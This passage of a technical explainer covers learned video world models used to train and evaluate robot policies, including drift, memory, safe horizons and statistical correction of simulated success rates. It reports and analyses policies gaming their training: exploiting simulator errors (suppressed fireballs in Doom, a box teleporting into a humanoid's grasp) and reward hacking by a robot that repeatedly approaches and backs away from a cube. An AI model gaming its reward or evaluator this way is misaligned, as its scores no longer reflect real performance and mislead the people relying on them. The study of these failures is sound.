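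Their own method, Step Forcing, trains the model to predict clean frames from history that is only slightly wrong. To make this history, developers add noise to each recorded frame, and the model removes some of it in a single step. The resulting frames stay close to the recording but contain the kind of mistakes the model makes. Because each one starts from a recorded frame, errors can't build up from frame to frame, and a computer can produce all the flawed frames at once. In a random share of cases, the method skips the denoising step and uses the noisy recording directly, which keeps the actions matched to their real effects.

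Jeon and colleagues tested the methods on small videos of a robot pushing objects. They trained on 15-frame clips and generated 30 frames. The table gives LPIPS, a measure of how different two images look, where 0 means identical.

| History used in training | Error within the training length | Error beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 0.055 | 0.106 |
| Real frames with noise | 0.069 | 0.112 |
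| Self-generated (Self Forcing) | 0.055 | 0.108 |
| Slightly flawed (Step Forcing) | 0.053 | 0.077 |

Step Forcing made little difference within the training length but cut the error beyond it by about 27% compared with the next best method. In a larger test on real robot recordings, the researchers removed each part of the method and measured FVD (lower is better) for the wrist camera. The full method scored 231. Removing the model's own flawed frames raised the score to 259, and removing the direct use of recordings raised it to 294, so keeping the history tied to real data mattered more than exposing the model to its own mistakes. The remaining weakness is that objects become inconsistent during long contact.

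### Remembering earlier frames

Memory helps the model remember earlier state, and it also reduces drift because the model can compare new frames with old ones. Ma and colleagues' version permanently stores the first frame, along with summaries of recent, middle and distant history. It improved Wan 2.1 throughout the 40-second run, though FVD still nearly tripled from the first block to the last.

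*dWorldEval* uses a less compute-intensive design that stores four low-resolution keyframes, spaced 2 to 8 actions apart, along with their frame numbers. It measures drift by simulating a sequence of movements and then the same movements in reverse, which should return the scene to its starting image. The table gives the LPIPS difference between the first and last images after different numbers of action chunks in each direction.

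| Model | 5 chunks | 10 chunks | 15 chunks | 20 chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dWorldEval* | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| *dWorldEval* without memory | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| WorldGym | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| *WorldEval* | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The comparison with and without memory is the most useful part of this test. A still picture would get a perfect score, as it would on the background-stability measure. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that the test is unreliable for competing models that don't follow actions closely.

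Better memory also raised the correlation between simulated and reference success rates from 0.786 to 0.910 on LIBERO, a benchmark of tasks in a physics engine. On a real two-armed robot, the correlation with better memory was 0.918. Li and colleagues report that drift caused false failures, which broke the correlation with real performance. *Mem-World* (2026) found the same pattern across five real tasks. Its memory-based model reached a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.85 for Ctrl-World, whose simulated success rates dropped sharply on long tasks.

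Memory can't correct a false event, because it preserves the event like any other. *dWorldEval* tries to prevent such events. Its network processes actions in the same sequence as the images, while most rivals add actions as a side input that the images can overwhelm. Its training data includes failed attempts, and it predicts a measure of task progress, counting an attempt as a success only when that measure reaches 1. WorldGym's error in predicting how the scene changed rose from 0.347 on recordings of successful attempts to 0.650 on recordings of failed ones, while *dWorldEval*'s rose only from 0.315 to 0.352.

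### Short rollouts and longer steps

Another remedy is to stop each simulated run before the errors grow large. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, start each run from a state that the agent visited in the real environment and continue it for only a few steps. The real environment in their experiments was itself a physics engine, and the tasks lasted 1,000 steps.

Janner and colleagues got their best results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, by gradually lengthening the model's rollouts from 1 step to 15 during training. Single-step rollouts kept much of the benefit, 200-step rollouts did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for effective learning. On Ant, a four-legged robot, their method needed 300,000 real steps to reach the performance that a leading method without a model reached in 3 million. Yet their first worst-case formula for such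 rollouts, taken literally, implied that the model should never be used. The formula supported short rollouts only after they added measurements of how well the model handled new policies.

Short rollouts work well for training but are less useful for judging a complete plan. A 15-step rollout covers a twentieth of a 300-step plan. Testing the rest with short rollouts would require starting states from later in the plan, which are available only if someone has already carried out a similar plan.

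Longer rollouts have become more practical since 2019. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses 100 models instead of the usual handful and normalises the signals inside each network. It proves that the average predicted state's distance from its starting point grows at most linearly with the number of steps. This bound rules out runaway predictions, but a model that predicted steady movement in the wrong direction would also satisfy it.

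Developers can also reduce the number of predictions by making each one cover more time. At 8 actions per prediction, a 300-step task needs 38 predictions instead of 300. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes Diffusion World Model, which predicts many future steps in one pass and performed 44% better than one-step models on a set of simulated movement tasks. *Value function estimation using conditional diffusion models for control* (2023) presents a method that samples the state at any chosen future time without predicting the states in between, so no error passes from one prediction to the next.

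When a model predicts in longer steps, the policy can't react to what happens between them. The model in the 2023 method learns where each policy that supplied its training data tends to end up, so it can't evaluate a new policy by running it. Longer steps also had a drawback in the weather emulator Pangu-Weather, whose 24-hour network responded less realistically to small disturbances than its 1-hour network.

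### Ten minutes in the Interactive World Simulator

*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest stable runs among these robot models. Like most video world models, its simulator predicts compressed images. During training, the researchers add a little noise to the frame history so that the model still works when its own frames are imperfect. The simulator runs at 15 frames a second for more than ten minutes on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, and the published examples extend to step 6,000.

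The models are small and specialised. For each of six real tasks, such as threading a rope through clips or sweeping up a pile, one person spent around six hours recording about 600 episodes of moving the robot freely. Training took about 18 hours on one data-centre chip. The images are only 128 pixels square.

The researchers compared the predictions with real video over 192 steps, or 19.2 seconds. Averaged over all tasks, the simulator's PSNR was 25.8, compared with 20.8 for the next best model, and its FVD was 243, compared with 799.

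To test the simulator as a source of training data, people operated the simulated robot and recorded 100 successful demonstrations per task. The team trained several kinds of policy on these demonstrations, on 100 real ones, or on mixtures of the two.

| Policy | Average score, simulated data only | Average score, real data only |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 87.9% | 90.3% |
| ACT | 76.2% | 73.6% |
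| π0.5 | 73.1% | 88.8% |

Wang and colleagues call the results comparable, which is fair for the first two policies, where the gaps are too small to detect reliably with ten real trials per task. But for π0.5, training on simulated data lowered the score by nearly 16 points. In Robohub's *Interactive world simulator for robot policy training and evaluation* (2026), the lead author adds that policies trained only on simulated data kept working on the real robot while people disturbed the scene.

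The team also tested the simulator as an evaluator. They ran four kinds of policy, at several stages of training, on four tasks from 20 starting positions each, both in the simulator and on the real robot. The correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from 0.85 to 0.99 across tasks, and the simulated scores were slightly too high on three of the four. According to Robohub, the simulator can distinguish a rope that enters a clip from one that swings past it. The training data probably helps, since free movement includes the misses that most robot datasets leave out. All the starting positions were within the simulator's training range, so the test didn't measure its accuracy on unfamiliar scenes.

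### Does a stable run show an accurate one?

The simulator stayed stable in the ten-minute runs, but its accuracy was tested over much shorter periods: 19 seconds for the video comparison, 200 steps for most of the policy tests, and 600 steps (about a minute) for the longest one. A stable simulator can still be wrong, as when climate emulators run for simulated decades but misjudge how land responds to a warmer ocean.

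Some methods that make a simulator stable may hide errors. A model trained to turn flawed frames back into normal-looking ones may also undo failures that should persist, for example by returning a dropped cup to the robot's hand. Jeon and colleagues found that self-generated history weakens action following, which is consistent with this, though they didn't test for it directly.

The useful way to measure error over long simulated runs is to compare how often each outcome occurs in simulation and in reality, over many paired trials of tasks that really last ten minutes, such as clearing a crowded table. Comparing a simulated run with a real recording frame by frame wouldn't settle the question, because two real runs of the same policy also diverge after a while. The chance that a run contains a false event grows with its length, even when the picture stays sharp. If a simulator had a 5%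 chance each minute of showing an event that wouldn't have happened, about 40% of its ten-minute runs would contain at least one.

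## What happens when a policy is optimised inside a learned simulator?

False events turn up by chance in a long simulated run. Training a policy inside the simulator can make them common, because training reinforces whatever scores well, and a false success scores as well as a real one. Model exploitation means that a policy scores well because of a simulator's mistakes. Some policies trained entirely inside learned simulators still work in the real environment, including on robots. Their developers either limited what the policy could exploit or ran the policy in reality and used the results to correct the simulator.

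### A game without fireballs and a box that moves by itself

The best-known case is Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). In their task, set in the video game Doom, monsters throw fireballs across a room, and the agent scores one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100. An average of 750 counts as solving the task. They recorded an agent acting at random and used the recordings to train a neural network to predict the next frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small policy entirely inside the network's version of the game.

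In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that stopped the monsters from firing during some runs. When a fireball did begin to form, the policy moved in a way that extinguished it. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy could also read the network's internal state, which made such tricks easier to find.

Ha and Schmidhuber reduced the problem by raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random the network's predictions are. At a low temperature, the learned game runs almost the same way every time, so a trick that works once keeps working. At a higher temperature, fireballs move erratically and tricks are less reliable. The table gives average scores for policies trained at five temperatures.

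| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The policies trained at the two lowest temperatures almost reached the maximum score in the learned game, but in the real game they did no better than a random agent, which scores 210. Across the five temperature settings, the correlation between scores in the learned game and the real game is −0.91. That figure mixes five versions of the simulator, since a higher temperature also makes the learned game harder. Even so, someone with only the simulated scores would have picked the policy that does worst in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber could tell that a temperature of 1.15 worked best because they had the real game to test on.

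A much larger simulator failed in a similar way. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it. They had trained their 1.4-billion-parameter video world model on 16.5 hours of recordings in which the robot moved freely. In one simulated run, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it, as if pulled by an "invisible force".

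The team ran these policies on the real robot, where the tricks don't work, and trained the model further on the recordings. This corrected its predictions about such movements. After seven rounds, which added 4.4 hours of data, the final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts.

### Why optimising asks more than ranking

A rare error in the simulator affects only a few rollouts when a developer ranks fixed policies, but optimising a policy inside the simulator can make the same error common.

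Suppose the box jumps into the hand in 1 of every 10,000 simulated episodes. A developer who compares eight policies with 500 rollouts each would probably never see it happen, and one occurrence would change a policy's success rate by 0.2 percentage points. Amigo and colleagues trained their humanoid policy for 4 million simulated steps, or about 62,500 episodes of 64 steps. At the same rate, the jump would occur about six times. Each time, the policy would be rewarded for a lift it hadn't performed, and ordinary reinforcement learning would make the movements before the jump more likely. The jump would then happen more often and earn more reward, so an error that affected 0.01% of episodes before training could affect nearly all of them afterward.

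Policies exploit language-model judges in a similar way, but here even a perfect judge would pass the lift it was shown.

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of world model to rank and optimise policies. A robot arm played with objects unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time, while a vision-language model proposed things to try. The 30 hours of recordings include missed grasps, slips and collisions. For 18 policies, the success rates predicted by a world model trained on these recordings had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones, based on 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy. Reinforcement learning inside the model then raised the real-robot success rate of a policy that had learned from fewer than 10 demonstrations by up to 65%.

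A comparison world model was trained on successful human demonstrations. Policies optimised inside it gained less, and training became unstable. The policy began to exploit cases where the model showed failures as successes, and real success rates then fell.

With six hours of training data each, the model trained on demonstrations and the one trained on play had similar average LPIPS errors on successful attempts, 0.084 and 0.082. A test on those attempts alone would hardly have distinguished the two kinds of data. On missed grasps, the play-trained model had a lower error, 0.066 compared with 0.080. Accuracy on failures matters a great deal because policies miss many grasps during training.

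### Two rankings that disagree

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines model exploitation mathematically. A simulator is exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality, whether or not training ever finds that pair.

Near any simulator's best policies, there are almost always pairs of policies that the simulator ranks in the wrong order. Suppose a robot policy has two adjustable settings, speed and grip force. In reality, one notch more speed adds 3 points to the score and one notch more force adds 1. In the simulator, the gains are 2 points and 1 point, so it correctly predicts that both changes help. But a policy that is 2 notches faster and grips 5 notches more weakly would score 1 point higher than the current one in reality and 1 point lower in the simulator.

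| | Gain from speed | Loss from weaker grip | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | +6 | −5 | +1 |
| Simulator | +4 | −5 | −1 |

The new policy is better in reality but worse in the simulator. A more accurate simulator might put the gain from speed at 2.9 points. It would still rank some pairs wrongly, such as a policy and a version of it that is 10 notches faster and grips 29.5 notches more weakly, but the change needed is much larger and the disagreement is smaller. The rankings match for every pair only if speed and force trade off in exactly the same ratio in the simulator as in reality, at every setting.

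The paper proves a general version of this for any set of policies that contains at least one policy along with all small adjustments to it. The simulator and the real environment rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders, unless the simulator ranks every pair correctly or one of the two environments gives every policy the same score. The result also holds when the set is restricted to policies close to the best, or to nearly deterministic policies. Neural-network policies have millions of parameters, so they form very rich sets of this kind.

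The theorem doesn't apply to a short list of fixed policies, and a simulator with mistaken physics can rank eight particular policies perfectly. The paper found no conditions that would guarantee a useful imperfect simulator for any finite list. Its counterexample is harmless, though, because every possible simulator ranks its three policies correctly. The mathematics and the robot studies therefore both indicate that ranking a few policies can be much safer than optimising over all of them.

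The definition of model exploitation adapts an earlier one for reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. In reward hacking, two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders in the same environment. In model exploitation, the reward function stays the same and the order of the two policies reverses between two environments. The paper proves that every case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking, but the reverse isn't always possible.

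Both problems can occur in one project. Amigo and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to push a cube into a goal. The reward was 1 for each frame that looked like progress and 10 for each frame in which the cube reached the goal. With a standard reinforcement learning method and short episodes, the policy repeatedly approached the cube and backed away, collecting the small reward each time. This is reward hacking, because the policy would earn the same reward even if the simulated motion were perfectly accurate.

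### The safe horizon

Small disagreements may not matter, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also examines when large ones are impossible. It keeps the simulation lemma's assumptions about rewards and defines δ as the largest per-step error for any state and action. It measures planning length by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is also the highest possible total reward.

Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it keeps hold of a glass. In reality, a firm grip never slips and a loose grip has a 1% chance of dropping the glass at each step. The simulator swaps these two probabilities, so δ is 0.01. The scores below assume an effective horizon of 11 steps.

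| Grip | Real score | Simulated score |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | 11 | 10 |
| Loose | 10 | 11 |

A policy optimised in this simulator would choose the loose grip and lose 1 point out of 11.

No simulator with the same δ can produce a worse disagreement than this one. The safe horizon H is therefore the longest effective horizon at which a simulator and reality can't disagree about a pair of policies by more than a chosen tolerance ε in both directions. It satisfies

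(H − 1)(H − ε) = ε/δ.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is 100, so H is 11. One minute of video at 24 frames a second has a horizon of 1,440 steps. If the developer tolerates a disagreement of a tenth of the maximum score, or 144 points, δ must be below about 0.00008, which is one wrong frame in about 13,000. Predicting eight frames at a time would shorten the horizon to 180 predictions and raise the limit on δ to about 0.0006, but each prediction would have to get all eight frames right.

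Nobody can currently certify a video model this way. The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and actions, and δ is the largest error anywhere, including in situations no policy would reach. The limit can also be far above the actual disagreement. The paper compares the two at an effective horizon of 10 steps, using some small examples in which policies have a single adjustable setting. In one, δ is 0.64, the limit is 8.52 and the largest actual disagreement is 4.35. In another, δ is 0.81, the limit is 8.79 and the largest actual disagreement is only 0.66. In a third, δ is 0.14, the limit is 5.58 and the simulator ranks every policy correctly.

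The theorem also does not show how common the wrongly ranked pairs are or how easily training finds them, and according to the paper, small, rare inversions are unlikely to matter for safety. The Doom and humanoid cases are better evidence that training finds large inversions in practice.

### Penalising uncertainty

One defence is to lower the reward wherever the simulator is likely to be wrong. *MOPO* (2020) does this for offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy trains only on recordings made earlier. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it, the adjusted reward is

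r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where r is the simulated reward for taking action a in state s, u is the simulator's estimated uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ = 2, a successful grasp worth 1 point earns 0.9 if the uncertainty is 0.05, but loses 0.2 if the uncertainty is 0.6. MOReL, another method from 2020, adds a dead-end state to the simulator and sends the policy there whenever it tries something too uncertain.

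The usual way to estimate u is to train an ensemble, which is several networks trained on the same recordings from different initial weights. Their predictions are similar where data is plentiful and differ more where it is scarce, so their disagreement is a rough measure of the model's uncertainty due to limited data.

*MOPO* proves that its trained policy does about as well as the best policy that stays where u is small, assuming that u accounts for the simulator's true error. According to *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024), practical versions lack such a guarantee and use rules of thumb based on ensembles instead. Networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If the recordings show mostly successes, every network may predict success after a failed grasp, and the penalty would be close to zero. Amigo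 and colleagues found a related weakness in a small world model that they tested on the humanoid. Its predictions from the same starting point differed from one another by only about 28% as much as they differed from reality, compared with 67% for the large model.

A penalty that is too strong makes the policy avoid useful but unfamiliar actions. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often falls short of expert performance even when its data includes expert behaviour. Still, *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses an adapted version of the penalty to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

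Training several copies of a billion-parameter video model takes a great deal of computation. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, instead trained one extra network to estimate how unreliable each generated clip is. For its training data, they fed recorded actions from successful and failed attempts to the world model and compared the generated clips with the real video on visual features, depth, motion and image quality. The network's score, H, runs from 0 to 1 and adjusts the reward as follows:

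R̂ = (1 − αH)R,

where R is the original reward and α sets the strength of the penalty. (This H has no connection with the safe horizon.)

On the LIBERO benchmark, the method raised the average success rate from 48.7% to 63.7%, compared with 60.9% for the strongest competing method. Chen and colleagues chose α separately for each group of tasks, and the best value was 0.3 for two groups and 1 for the third. Choosing α this way requires many trials in the true environment, which would be difficult for a developer who relies on a learned simulator because real trials are scarce.

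The formula also gives some reward to false successes. With α = 0.3, a clip with the worst possible H keeps 70% of its original reward, while an accurately simulated failure earns nothing. Training would therefore favour the false success over the accurately simulated failure, although it would favour an accurately simulated success over both.

### Staying close to recorded behaviour

Another defence is to keep the policy close to the behaviour in the recordings the simulator was trained on. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), relies partly on this. Its task was to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

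The team used 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never let the agent practise in the game. They first trained a world model to predict the video from the player's actions. They then trained a policy to copy the players and a reward model to recognise when a player had completed one of 20 smaller tasks. Finally, the policy practised inside the world model, starting from recorded situations, with a penalty for departing from a frozen earlier version of itself.

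Half of the clips used to train the policy and reward showed a player completing a task. To avoid optimism bias in the world model, Hafner and colleagues left that half out when training the model's predictions at this stage.

In 1,000 hour-long test episodes in the real Minecraft game, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and found diamonds 0.7% of the time. A general vision-language model trained to imitate the recordings Dreamer 4 learned from made the pickaxe in 11% of episodes. An earlier version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), also found diamonds, but it practised for 100 million steps in the game itself.

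To check how well the world model follows actions, a person tried to complete 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier Minecraft model. After a player placed a few blocks in Oasis, the model often added large structures that nobody had built. A policy trained there could learn that placing a few blocks is enough to make a wall.

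Dreamer 4's world model receives only the last 9.6 seconds as input, and objects in the simulated inventory sometimes change. The agent could still perform hour-long tasks because a fixed sequence of prompts broke them into smaller ones, and a separate network estimated the rewards after the end of each simulated run. These results are strong evidence that a policy can improve inside a learned simulator without further real practice. But the real environment was a game with exact rules, and the recordings already contained the skills the agent needed. Staying close to recorded behaviour is less useful for untried plans, which are often the ones people most want to check.

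### Patching the simulator with real trials

Amigo and colleagues use each exploit to decide what data to collect next. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) use a similar cycle in *World-VLA-Loop*. They train a policy in the world model, run it on the real robot, add its successes and near misses to the training data, retrain the world model and repeat.

The training data includes near misses to counter optimism bias. When Liu and colleagues left them out, the share of real-robot test clips that showed the correct outcome fell from 90% to 54%. Removing the part of the world model that predicts success or failure also made the generated videos less accurate.

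The two real tasks were placing a cup on a plate and pushing a cube into a dustpan. In the first round, the policy learned to move in front of the cube, a flaw the world model failed to show. After the team added real recordings of the policy's attempts, the next policy pushed more precisely. Each round of policy training started from the same original policy, so longer training can't explain the second round's improvement.

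| Task | Original policy | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the cup | 4 of 30 | 11 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Push the cube | 8 of 30 | 12 of 30 | 16 of 30 |

The gain from the second round was four trials on each task, which is small enough to be partly luck. The overall gain on the cup task is too large for luck to be a likely explanation.

Patching requires real trials, which a learned simulator is supposed to save, but the saving can still be large. The humanoid policy's 4 million simulated steps correspond to about 111 hours of robot time, compared with 4.4 hours of targeted real recordings and the 16.5 hours collected at the start. People can also look for errors before training begins. Amigo and colleagues used a virtual-reality headset to act inside the world model and collected more data wherever the model behaved wrongly.

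The method assumes that failed trials are harmless and that someone can recognise an exploit when it fails in reality. A robot that reaches for a box and misses does no damage, so the team could run seven rounds. Each round removes the exploits that the latest policy found. Success in the final trials is evidence about the final policy, but a new policy may still find other exploits in the patched simulator.

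### Results on real robots

The table compares policies trained by copying demonstrations with policies trained inside a learned simulator. Liu et al. and Chen et al. started from the copying policy and improved it, while Amigo et al. trained theirs from scratch.

| Work | Task | Copying demonstrations | Trained in the simulator | Real trials each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Place the cup | 13% | 50% | 30 |
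| Liu and colleagues | Push the cube | 27% | 53% | 30 |
| Chen and colleagues | Put a tissue in a box | 75% | 85% | 20 |
| Chen and colleagues | Put headphones on a stand | 60% | 75% | 20 |
| Amigo and colleagues | Four-legged robot pushes a cube | 60% | 90% | 10 |
| Amigo and colleagues | Humanoid lifts a box | 70% | 80% | 10 |

The simulator-trained policy did better in every row, though most rows have too few trials to establish a difference on their own. The 60% for the four-legged robot is generous, because the cube never fully entered the goal and the team counted attempts that came close. On the humanoid task, the simulator-trained policy was ahead by one trial.

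The simulator's accuracy made a large difference. When Amigo and colleagues trained the policy in a small video model instead of their large one, it failed all 30 real trials across three tasks. The training method also mattered. A policy trained in the large humanoid simulator with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, lifted the box in 1 of 10 real attempts, compared with 8 of 10 for the team's own method. A simulator may therefore be good enough for one training method but not for another.

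All these tasks are short. The humanoid's training episodes lasted 6.4 seconds, and Liu and colleagues left longer tasks for later work because their simulated video deteriorated badly after about 300 frames. Even the best of these policies failed in at least 10% of real trials, so a developer would still need real tests before relying on such a policy.

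## How can a learned simulator be tested before it is trusted?

A few dozen paired real and simulated trials can correct a learned simulator's estimate of a policy's average success rate and show how far to rely on it. They reveal little about rare disasters, new conditions or a policy that has changed since the trials. Regulators of driverless cars therefore accept simulation only alongside real driving tests, and some researchers want mathematical guarantees of safety.

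Checking that a simulator predicts well is not enough. The review *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) argues that accurate prediction doesn't make a world model safe, because errors in its observations, memory, scoring or updates can also lead to unsafe decisions.

### Correcting a simulated success rate

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, tested it on data from fields such as astronomy and ecology, and it works whatever model supplies the predictions. To apply it to a robot policy, a developer averages the results of many simulated attempts, then adds the average error measured on a smaller number of paired trials:

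estimate = (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) + (1/n) Σ [Yᵢ − f(Xᵢ)].

N is the number of simulated attempts and n is the number of paired trials. X is a starting scene, f(X) is the simulated result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and Y is the real result.

Suppose a robot policy succeeds in 45% of 5,000 simulated attempts. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 22 times in the simulator and 30 times on the real robot. The simulated success rate is therefore 16 points too low on average, and the corrected estimate is 45 + 16 = 61%. This correction would remove the kind of error found in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, where simulated success rates were consistently below the real ones.

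The correction has its own chance error, because 50 trials measure the simulator's bias only roughly. The variance of the estimate is

σ²(f)/N + σ²(Y − f)/n,

where σ²(f) is the variance of the simulated results and σ²(Y − f) is the variance of the differences between real and simulated results. Simulated attempts cost little, so the developer can make N large and the first term small. The second term shrinks only with more real trials or a simulator that gets more single attempts right.

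For example, suppose there are 50 paired trials and 5,000 simulated ones, and the success rate is 60% both in reality and in the simulator. If the two agree on 90% of attempts, the simulator wrongly shows success in 5% and failure in another 5%. The differences between real and simulated results then have a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the real results. The variance of the estimate is 0.10/50 + 0.24/5,000 = 0.00205, so the standard error is 4.5 percentage points, compared with 6.9 from the 50 real trials alone. Reaching 4.5 points without the simulator would take about 117 real trials.

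| Agreement on single attempts | Standard error, in points | Equivalent real trials | Equivalent real trials, with a tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76% | 7.0 | 50 | 66 |
| 90% | 4.5 | 117 | 132 |
| 99% | 1.6 | 970 | 990 |

At 76% agreement, the differences vary as much as the real results do, so the simulator adds nothing. The made-up simulator that ranked policies perfectly despite passing 30% of the attempts that would fail has exactly this agreement for a policy with 60% real success. A simulator can therefore correlate perfectly with reality across policies and still not help measure any one of them this way.

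The last column comes from a refinement that multiplies the simulated results by a weight, λ, in both parts of the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026), which applies the method to automatic text grading, explains that with the right weight, the estimate is guaranteed to be at least as precise as one from the real trials alone. At 76% agreement, the best weight is about 0.5. If the simulator is useless, the best weight is zero and the estimate uses only the real trials. In practice, the developer has to estimate λ from the data. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) proves the guarantee for large samples, so with 50 trials the estimate may be slightly less precise than one from the real trials alone.

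Running more simulations helps only up to a point. At 90% agreement, the formula without the weight makes the 50 paired trials equivalent to 117 real trials, and an unlimited number of simulations would raise that only to 120.

### Sixty paired trials on a robot arm

In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a 3D model of each from a single photograph. Each test used 60 paired trials and up to several hundred or a few thousand additional simulated trials with other objects of similar types. Scoring gave partial credit, such as 0.5 for a successful grasp.

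| Policy and starting positions | Correlation on paired trials | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|
| Policy trained only to move a tomato, five positions | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0, trained on seven objects, four positions | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0, three easier positions | −0.05 | none |

The last two rows use the same policy and the same simulator. The simulator correctly showed that the fourth position was harder, which is enough to produce a moderate correlation, but it couldn't predict which attempts would fail among the three easier positions. A simulator that only separates obviously easy cases from obviously hard ones can therefore still have a good overall figure.

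Chance also limits how often a simulator and a real robot agree on individual attempts. If every attempt succeeded at random 60% of the time, even a perfect simulator would agree with the real robot on only 52% of attempts. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging 20 simulated attempts from positions within a 2-centimetre square around the real position, and by using the same random seed in both settings.

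They also compared their method with an older one, control variates, by using two versions of the simulator and treating one as reality. Control variates sometimes gave narrower confidence intervals, but as simulated trials were added, these could contain the true value less often than the stated confidence level implies. Their own method keeps its stated confidence level with small samples, and its intervals stop narrowing once the number of paired trials limits their precision.

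Badithela and colleagues used a physics engine as their simulator and left video world models to future work, noting that these are faster to set up but still generate false events. The same formula applies to a learned simulator. The Veo study ran paired trials that would suit the method, but reported uncorrected success rates.

### New scenes, new policies and rare disasters

The basic formula assumes that the paired trials are a random sample of the scenes the developer cares about. If a simulator scores a policy 10 points too low in bright rooms and 30 points too high in dim ones, a developer who runs paired trials only in bright rooms will add 10 points to every simulated score. The estimate for dim rooms will then be 40 points too high instead of 30. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some changes in conditions, but the paired trials must still contain information about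 the new conditions.

The correction also applies only to the policy in the paired trials, so the developer needs new trials after each round of training. Suppose the simulator underrates a policy's success rate by 5 percentage points. The developer then trains the policy further in the simulator, where it learns to exploit an error that lets a box slide into its hand. The simulated success rate rises to 90% and the old correction raises it to 95%, but the real robot may succeed only 20% of the time.

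The formula is also valid only if the paired trials played no part in building the simulator. A simulator patched with recordings of failed attempts may become accurate on those attempts without improving on others, and the trials used for patching can no longer be used to measure its error.

Rare disasters are the hardest to test for. If a policy fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials with no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance falls to 5% after 2,995 trials, so a developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. The general version is called the rule of three. After n trials with no failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If one failure occurs, the number of trials needed rises to about 4,700.

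At the pace of the 100-hour robot evaluation described earlier, 3,000 attempts would take 120 hours, which a company could manage. Showing a failure rate below 1 in a million would take 3 million attempts, or 120,000 hours.

Paired trials don't avoid this problem. A 1-in-1,000 disaster has a 95% chance of never occurring in 50 of them. A simulator that can never show the disaster would then agree with reality in all 50, and the formula would estimate its error as zero, with an extremely narrow and wrong confidence interval. Methods designed for small samples, like the one Badithela and colleagues use, give a wider interval, which reflects how little 50 trials can show about rare events.

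Simulation can help more if we also know something about how rare events arise. Badithela and colleagues mention research on self-driving cars that used importance sampling, which simulates dangerous situations far more often than they occur and then weights the results by their real frequency. Suppose road records show that a car pulls out dangerously close once in 10,000 trips. If a policy avoids a crash in all 3,000 simulated versions of this event, its failure rate there is below about 1 in 1,000, and its overall rate of such crashes is below about 1 in 10 million trips. This method needs far fewer real trials, but it depends on the simulator being accurate in those situations, and it does not account for dangers missing from the road records.

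### Estimates of the simulator's own uncertainty

Testers could make better use of real trials if they had a reliable estimate of where the simulator is likely to be wrong. This estimate involves two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from chance in the world, as when the same push tips a cup over only some of the time, and no amount of data removes it. The other comes from gaps in the model's knowledge, such as when its training data contains no glass cups, and more data can reduce it.

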